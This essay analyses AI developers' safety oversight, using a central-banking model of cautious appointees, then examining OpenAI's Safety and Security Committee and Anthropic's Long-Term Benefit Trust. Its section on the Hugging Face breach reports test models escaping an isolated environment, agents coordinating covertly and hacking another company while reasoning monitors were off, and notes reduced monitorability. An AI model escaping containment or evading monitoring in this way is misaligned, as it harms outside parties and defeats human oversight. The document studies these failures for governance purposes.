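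This example involves no promise. The firm wants to release the 3% model in spring and still wants to in autumn, and nobody's expectations affect its earnings, so it has no selfish reason to appoint an overseer who would stop at 1%. If it appoints anyone, it will want someone who stops at 5%, as it would itself. In Rogoff's model, the government appoints a conservative central banker because inflation hurts the public it serves, but the outsiders who would suffer from an AI accident don't appoint the firm's overseer.

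The same numbers can illustrate a commitment problem. Suppose the next model is equally likely to have a risk of 0.5% or 3%, and nobody yet knows which. Recruits and customers will do things now that are worth T to the firm, such as accepting lower pay or signing long contracts, but only if they trust it not to release the riskier model. Without that trust, the firm releases the model in either case and expects to gain 6.5, the average of 9 for the safer model and 4 for the riskier one. With an overseer who blocks any release with a risk above 1%, it expects 4.5 plus T. A promise alone would not earn T, because after collecting T the firm could still gain another 4 by releasing the riskier model.

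The firm will therefore appoint the overseer if T is more than 2. Refusing the riskier model saves society 20 half the time, or 10 on average, whatever T is. If T is only 1, the firm won't appoint the overseer, because doing so would lose it 1, even though it would save society 10. Even if T is 5, the firm has no reason to choose an overseer stricter than recruits and customers demand. In this example, one who stopped at 2% would serve it equally well.

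The most direct remedy for harm to outsiders is to make the firm pay for more of it. A firm that bore the whole 1,000 would stop at 1% without any overseer. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but neither he nor thezvi thinks liability alone is enough. The remedy is weaker for the largest accidents because shareholders' losses are limited.

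Founders who care about outsiders have another reason to appoint a cautious overseer. They may expect to face stronger commercial pressure later, or to lose control to investors who care less. These founders do have a commitment problem, and an overseer whom their successors can't easily remove may be worth a good deal of lost profit to them. The argument works only while such people are in charge, so they would need to appoint the overseer before the pressure grows or they lose control.

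### When rivals slow down too

A central bank sets monetary policy for a whole country, but an overseer inside an AI developer controls only that developer's models. Rivals might respond to the developer's caution by slowing down too, or they might take its customers.

Economists have studied a similar choice in ordinary industries, which they call strategic delegation. In *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), John Vickers showed that an owner who wants only profit can earn more by hiring a manager who wants something else, because rivals react to the manager. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) that the best kind of manager depends on how firms compete. When firms choose how much to produce, an owner gains from a manager who is keen on sales, since rivals expect high output and cut their own. If firms compete on price instead,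 the owner gains from a manager who cares less about sales and keeps prices high, since rivals then raise theirs.

To apply this to AI, suppose two developers each have a model with a 3% accident risk, which three more months of work would reduce to 0.5%. As before, each would bear 200 of the cost of its own accident. Each earns 10 if they release at the same time, now or later. If customers are slow to switch, a developer that releases alone earns 14 and the other earns 4. If they switch quickly, the figures are 18 and 2. Subtracting expected accident losses gives these profits:

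| What the developers do | Customers slow to switch | Customers quick to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 9 each | 9 each |
| Both release now | 4 each | 4 each |
| One releases now, one waits | 8 for the first, 3 for the second | 12 for the first, 1 for the second |

When customers are slow to switch, each developer does best by copying the other. If both expect a race, both release and earn 4. Suppose one developer visibly gives the decision to an overseer who would refuse any model with a 3% risk. Its rival then knows that the developer will wait, and earns 9 by waiting too, compared with 8 by releasing. The cautious developer's profit rises from 4 to 9. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to appoint someone cautious, even if customers and staff don't reward it for promising caution.

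Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, argues in an essay on restraint that AI development may resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt. In his two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country has a reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but may well prefer to wait if it expects its rival to wait.

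When customers switch quickly, a rival earns more by releasing its model, regardless of what the cautious developer does. In that case, appointing the overseer cuts the cautious developer's profit from 4 to 1 and raises the rival's from 4 to 12. The public still benefits, because the combined chance of an accident falls from about 6% to about 3.5%. But the developer has no selfish reason to appoint the overseer, and it may not stay at the frontier if it does.

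A rival's beliefs matter as much as its customers do. A rival that expects to bear no accident costs, or doesn't believe in the danger, would release first even in the slow-switching market, because 14 is more than 10. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a cautious appointee might persuade a rival with the same fears as the developer to wait, while a less worried company overtakes them both.

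Strategic delegation can also favour an overseer who is less cautious than the developer. If rivals would abandon a market once they saw that the developer was determined to be first, the developer would profit from putting such a person in charge.

All of this depends on rivals being able to see how cautious the overseer is. OpenAI has said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Anthropic's conditional promises to delay let it offer restraint without losing the market to rivals, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. At an OpenAI staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement may be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears,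 pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Events in 2026 are consistent with rivals matching each other's caution, but they don't establish it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The company says that holding back its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's delay came in November. Both companies faced the same public alarm about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, so each might have slowed down regardless of what the other did.

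How long a developer can wait also depends on its lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", which means slowing down without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. If a developer has a three-month lead, its overseer can insist on three months of extra safety work with little harm to its competitive position. After that, each refusal to release the model harms the developer more and restrains less of the industry.

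### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A central bank that allows too much inflation can try to correct the mistake by raising interest rates the following year, though this may be painful. A developer can likewise withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a model that thieves have copied, and nobody can undo a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

This makes waiting more valuable, even for an overseer who weighs harm exactly as society does. In the earlier example, the release is worth 10 and an accident does 1,000 in harm. Suppose the risk of an accident is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%. The average is 0.8%, below society's limit of 1%, so releasing now brings an expected gain of 2. Suppose also that three months of testing would reveal the true risk but reduce the value of the release to 8. Society could then release the model only if the risk were 0.1%,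 when the gain would be 8 minus 1 in expected harm, or 7. There is a 50% chance of that, so the expected gain from waiting is 3.5. If the developer could release now and undo any harm later, it would have less need to wait. This is a reason for patience and better tests, but it does not by itself require an overseer who exaggerates the harm.

Delay can also do lasting damage, because a careful developer that falls behind in a race may never regain its influence. This is why Anthropic argues that one developer pausing on its own could make the world less safe. The argument is reasonable when a less careful rival is close, but a developer can make it about almost any release, and one under commercial pressure will be too easily convinced by it. The argument should therefore be assessed by people who do not stand to gain from the outcome.

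Because disasters are rare, it is also hard for outsiders to judge how cautious an overseer is. The public can compare each month's inflation figures with what the central banker promised. But an AI developer that released ten models, each with a 3% risk of an accident, would still have about a 74% chance of having no accidents, compared with 95% if each risk were 0.5%. Ten releases without an accident are therefore weak evidence of caution. Recruits, legislators and rivals would learn more from seeing which models an overseer had refused to release, and why.

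## What has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee been able to do?

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) said that it has twice formally asked the company to delay a model and that nobody resisted. It has the authority to do much more, including stopping a release that the company's own risk rules would allow. The committee grew out of the nonprofit board that tried and failed to remove the chief executive in 2023.

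### From dismissing the chief executive to advising him

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had full legal control of the company and no duty to investors when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

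The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but most of the company's value depended on its staff, who could leave. Some people concluded that boards of this kind have too much power. Dismissing a chief executive is also a poor way to handle a disagreement about a single model, and a board with no milder option will tend to tolerate a great deal and then overreact.

The committee that OpenAI (2024) formed in May 2024 could only make recommendations to the full board. Its four members were the chair, Bret Taylor, two other directors, and Altman, who as chief executive was helping to advise on whether his own company was being careful enough. Fortune (2024) noted that his membership was likely to attract scrutiny.

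Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release. This gave the committee real power over releases, but it still relied mainly on the people who wanted to release the models for information about them.

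### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI then set out to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that could raise money more easily. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments.

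Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees safety and security in both the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

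The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a delay would cost $2 billion, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger to the public, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore it. They may still believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or to earn enough to pay for its research. Those beliefs will often lead them to approve the same release that they would have approved for profit, and outsiders can't see which reason decided the matter.

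*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to take away. The nonprofit now has to notify California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, before materially changing the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If they disagree about what it means, a San Francisco court decides. Rogoff wanted a similar obstacle for central banks. OpenAI's obstacle is low, though, because the clause requires only notice of a change, not Bonta's consent.

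It's also unclear exactly which powers the agreement protects. It refers to a resolution the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 and to the committee's practice before the restructuring. The resolution is not public, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out, and few outsiders knew what the practice was.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered in May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, it had asked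 for more information before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

This testimony is the best evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. Kolter had some reason to make the committee sound active, since the trial was partly about whether the nonprofit still mattered, but he was under oath and his claim was modest. In the passage the campaign quotes, he doesn't name the models, and the campaign complains that outsiders lack details of when and why the committee acted. Without those details, a delay could mean anything from a two-day wait for a missing test result to a two-month wait for better safeguards.

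The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Rogoff expected complaints about a central banker who was doing the job well. If the committee had held back a model that OpenAI badly wanted to release, somebody at the company would probably have complained too.

The committee's requests for information may matter more than its formal delays. It can ask for another test without finding that a model is dangerous or accusing anyone of carelessness. Executives can hardly object to such a request, and the release has to wait for the results.

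### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend.

Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline, largely from OpenAI's disclosures. As early as May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages when they should have been working separately, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed the tests three days later, after a repair. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI has acknowledged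 that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation.

A power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a test. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have required the company to monitor every such test. But it could hardly have intervened in the decisions that mattered, such as the one to resume testing on 7 July, because staff made them within days. The committee would have heard about them only if somebody had thought them serious enough to report, and the people closest to the tests had not understood how serious they were. A standing rule requiring monitoring of every dangerous test would have done more good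 than a veto, provided someone checked that staff followed it.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The committee's next big decision concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September after its August pause. OpenAI had determined that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether models are safe enough.

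That policy dated from April 2025 and contained no safeguards for critical models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. The policy also predated the restructuring, so it left out the committee's right to halt a release that met the thresholds. In August OpenAI promised to update the policy, and meanwhile adopted measures for Astra that included isolated testing, restricted network access and extra monitoring. The campaign accused the company of improvising.

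The committee presumably used its approval right to clear the release, or at least did not stop it. It had no established standard for critical capabilities to judge the model against. If a policy written a year earlier had required a particular safeguard, the committee could have refused the model simply because that safeguard was missing. Without such a policy, it had to argue with the company about what would be enough as the release approached.

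In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and it lacks the earlier commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. But California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each breach of it, while enforcement of the stricter first policy depends more on OpenAI's own management and the committee.

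Later in September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News attributed the decision to the company without mentioning the committee, which may never have had to consider it.

The committee may still have had an influence that a count of vetoes would miss, because executives who expect it to refuse a model, or to ask awkward questions about one, have a reason to fix the model first. But the committee does not deserve credit for every cautious decision, since public alarm and commercial interest also gave OpenAI reasons to hold a model back.

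### A member more worried than the firm

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped the US government test advanced models. He is keeping his government post but will stay out of all model evaluations there and anything that concerns OpenAI.

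In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation knew his views and praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. It said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

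Christiano's appointment is the closest OpenAI has come to appointing a conservative central banker. It also meets Rogoff's condition that the public should know whom it is dealing with, since Christiano published his views the day he was appointed. But those views are mostly about how likely a disaster is, which doesn't establish a preference gap.

Christiano and OpenAI's executives may not disagree about how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He disagrees with the company more clearly about its precautions.

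Rogoff's central banker also controls interest rates, whereas Christiano is one member of a committee. If the other members are satisfied with a model, he can argue or resign. He told readers not to take his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment therefore gives recruits, legislators and rivals little reason to trust OpenAI more until the committee does something they can see.

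The Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation is the better authority because it alone appoints the company's directors.

The attorneys general had given the Foundation one year to find a second director who served on its board and not on the company's. Christiano's appointment met that condition several weeks before the deadline. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and said it looked like public relations after the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but a worried overseer can ask the same questions whatever the company's motive for appointing him.

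### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The following week they wrote to the committee and to two other advisory bodies at the company. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts as they had before.

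The letter includes OpenAI's case only as accusations that the three reject. They deny giving The Information, a news outlet, material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still writing them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says board members and senior executives knew. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had already asked for the access to be removed when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that she reported it within minutes.

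These explanations are plausible, but people who have just lost their jobs can't settle whether their employer had good grounds for dismissing them. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, even from well-meaning employees. The researchers' request for clear written rules on working with outsiders makes sense whoever is right, because such rules would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

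The dismissals affect the committee because it depends on OpenAI's staff for information. A researcher who isn't sure what they could be fired for will be slower to raise a worry, and a committee of outside directors may never hear about it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

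The letter also supports one of the concerns in Not For Private Gain's report. The campaign had cited a press report that a new technique made Astra's behaviour harder to monitor. Korbak writes that his work included finding the cause of a drop in how well OpenAI could monitor the written reasoning of Astra-class models. So there was a drop, whether or not a new technique caused it. The researchers urged OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would make monitoring even harder, a request that falls within the committee's authority over model development.

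It's much less clear whether the committee could have done anything about the dismissals. Its known powers cover safety processes and models, and the public agreement doesn't settle whether firing the people who run those processes counts as a safety decision.

### Time, staff and divided loyalties

When the attorneys general published their agreements, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Calvin and four others signed Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive. The committee's members were all part-time.

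Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, seems not to think of the Foundation as an overseer with a staff. At the Musk trial, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The remark is weaker evidence than the critics suggest, because he was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to do. Still, four or five busy people can't check a large company's safety work by reading what it sends them.

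The Foundation could probably fix this. Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The contract implementing this is not public, so the committee may have more help than the critics could see. Staff on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they would expect to return to jobs there.

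The Foundation cannot easily confront the company when the same people run both. At the time of the report, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board; since Christiano's appointment, nine of eleven do. OpenAI must train these directors every year in their separate duties, which may remind them which board they are acting for. But they will still have approved the company's budget and heard its launch plans before they consider, as overseers, whether a launch is safe.

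Not For Private Gain counted six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market. They include D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that buy OpenAI's products. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

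The Foundation also has money at stake. The Not For Private Gain campaign estimates that the Foundation's shares in the company are worth about $190 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.9 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it had set for its spending in the coming year. It will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign warned in 2025 that this could bias the committee towards speed. Committee members would not personally receive any of the money, but directors who care about curing diseases may find it painful to lose money for that work, even though the mission-only rule is meant to keep profit out of safety decisions.

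The campaign's last major criticism was that OpenAI had not explained what counts as a safety and security matter. The committee's approval right and the ban on considering profit both depend on that definition. For example, the campaign asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If a military contract is only a commercial matter, the directors can weigh the revenue and the committee has no say. The campaign asked OpenAI to use the annual report required by the agreements to publish the relevant contract terms and describe how the committee had used its powers.

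OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked in October 2025 what would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Since the report, Christiano has given the committee technical expertise and become its second member without a vote on the company's board. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also admitted four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under an agreement with the White House. The dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to give such assessors employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that the November arrangement falls short of that promise, but welcomed it and thought the four groups were well chosen.

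California has meanwhile taken stronger action. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging in the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The defendants include both the company and the Foundation that oversees it.

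An OpenAI spokesman said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, that figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during tests and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

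Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the 2025 agreement. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. He is also asking for court orders that could change how it tests its models. A trial might also reveal what the committee knew before July, as Musk's lawsuit revealed the two formal delays.

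## How do Anthropic's trust and other developers' review bodies work?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but most of the people who run its parent foundation also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better separated from the company but has less direct influence over releases. Its trustees own no shares and can't stop a release themselves. They choose most of the directors, who supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive makes the decisions about models.

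### How the trust works

In September 2023 Anthropic announced that it had created a special class of stock, Class T, and given all of it to the trust. The stock earns no money and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but the trust can use it to elect and remove certain directors. The number of those directors was to grow over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting, and because it thought young companies often work best with few people to satisfy.

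The trust makes most of Anthropic's directors answerable to someone besides the shareholders. It is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated purpose, which is the same as the company's, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic expected the trustees, for example, to make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. It did not expect them to interfere in everyday commercial decisions.

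Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and current trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. Under the published rules, nobody at the company can end a trustee's service by declining to renew the term. It is harder to tell how much influence the company has through its right to be consulted, since a quiet objection to a candidate might be as effective as a veto.

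The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was a trustee until 2024. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism left more recently, saying he was grateful to know Anthropic remained in the hands of leaders who cared deeply about its mission. People often say such things when they leave, so outsiders can learn little from his statement about whether the trustees ever disagreed with those leaders.

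The other trustees Anthropic listed in July 2026 were Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and the newest, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The trust then had four trustees, although it is meant to have five.

Bernanke ran the kind of institution that Rogoff's theory is about, but this doesn't make him a conservative appointee for AI, because his career gives the public little idea of how cautious he would be about releasing a model. He has said that AI's potential is enormous, "and so is the range of outcomes", a view that almost anyone working in the field could accept. He probably knows more than any other trustee about making unpopular decisions under political pressure. Anthropic said that he would contribute to its economic research, among other things. None of the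 four is a technical AI safety researcher, as Christiano was, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise.

### A majority with an empty chair

The business ethicist Ewan Kingston recounts that the trust's directors became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority lasted about a month, until another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May.

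In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) worked out the consequences from the company's charter. The board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. With Kreps gone, the trust's three directors were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the two groups disagreed, the chief executive could break the tie.

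The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but they had not done so by 7 October. Perhaps they were looking for the right person during the preparations for the listing. Still, for almost five months the directors the trust had chosen could not have outvoted the chief executive without the support of at least one other director.

Even with its full majority on the board, the trust has only indirect control over the release of any particular model. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) reports that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees think a model due out on Friday is dangerous and Amodei disagrees, they can advise the board to stop him. If the directors refuse, the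 trustees can replace the ones they elected, and the new directors can order a delay or dismiss him. This could take weeks, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a sudden dismissal can go badly. The power to replace directors is better suited to changing how the company behaves over several years.

loops found that Anthropic must notify the trust before a few drastic steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a change in ownership of a majority of the shares. This gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene.

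### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50 after the company had sold them at $83 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The new shareholders have little control over Anthropic. It issued one Class F share to a company owned by its seven founders, and that share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders use it to elect every director the trust does not choose.

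Dario Amodei and the other founders control the Class F share jointly. Each has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement begins to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and the company cancels the share after another 450 days. The trust would keep its seats. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then move to staggered three-year terms. Such terms make it harder for outsiders to take over a board quickly.

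This protects Anthropic well against impatient investors, but less well against the founders' own financial interests. The Korea Times puts their combined stake at about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but the remaining fifth would still be worth about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each. A founder who is sincere about safety can still find it easier to believe test results that favour a launch, whereas the trustees don't have this financial conflict.

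The listing did not make the trust permanent. In 2023 Anthropic said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. loops found no such override in the charter before the listing. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's agreement, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the new prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through another special class of stock, Class E, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Ordinary investors therefore can't remove the trust by themselves, but the founders and employees it is supposed to check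 may be able to.

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, The Straits Times reports. It also disclosed that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. These warnings have some practical value for safety, because a shareholder who loses money when Anthropic holds back a model will find it harder to argue in court that the company didn't disclose the risk.

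Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee. Its audit and compensation committees have only independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's drug-industry experience is relevant because a drug company can't sell a new medicine until regulators have approved the evidence for it. But two part-time directors can't examine much themselves, and the company's main safety policy gives the committee no role.

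### Who approves the risks

That policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, its safeguards, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans for development or release can go ahead. Once they approve the report, they send it to the board and the trust with their decisions and the internal criticism.

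The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and decides how to interpret the policy. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both founders. Financial Express lists holdings for each of them, including some options, that were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, about the same as Dario Amodei's. The officer has the most direct access to the evidence and the clearest authority over a release, but almost none of the trustees' protection from commercial pressure.

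The board and the trust must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead depends largely on a comparison with rivals, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. Suppose Anthropic's model would create a 2% risk of some catastrophe if it were the only one in the world, but a rival already sells a similar model, so releasing Anthropic's would raise the total risk only from 2% to 2.2%. If Anthropic argues that its safeguards bring its model's risk below 2%, the chief executive and the officer can approve the report themselves. If it argues that the extra 0.2 percentage points hardly matter, they also need approval from the board and the trust.

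This involves the trustees where they are probably most useful, since they don't stand to gain from accepting the comparison. But someone must first decide whether the comparison plays a "major role" in the case, and that is presumably the officer, since the officer interprets the policy.

A bigger weakness is that risk reports don't accompany each release, so a model can come out months before the next report. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but the rule about approval by the board and the trust applies to the risk reports. The trustees might therefore refuse to approve a report on a model that customers are already using.

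### Outside reviewers and the trust

The trust gained further powers in April 2026, under version 3.2 of the policy. Anthropic must now brief the trust regularly. The trust can also require an outside review of a risk report, either public or private, and must approve the reviewers the company selects. The reviewing organisation and the reviewers themselves can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

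This is a sensible tool for trustees who lack technical training. If Bernanke doubts a claim about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, he can't check it himself, but he and his colleagues can insist that someone competent check it. The reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions and can publish their disagreements, provided they don't reveal confidential information.

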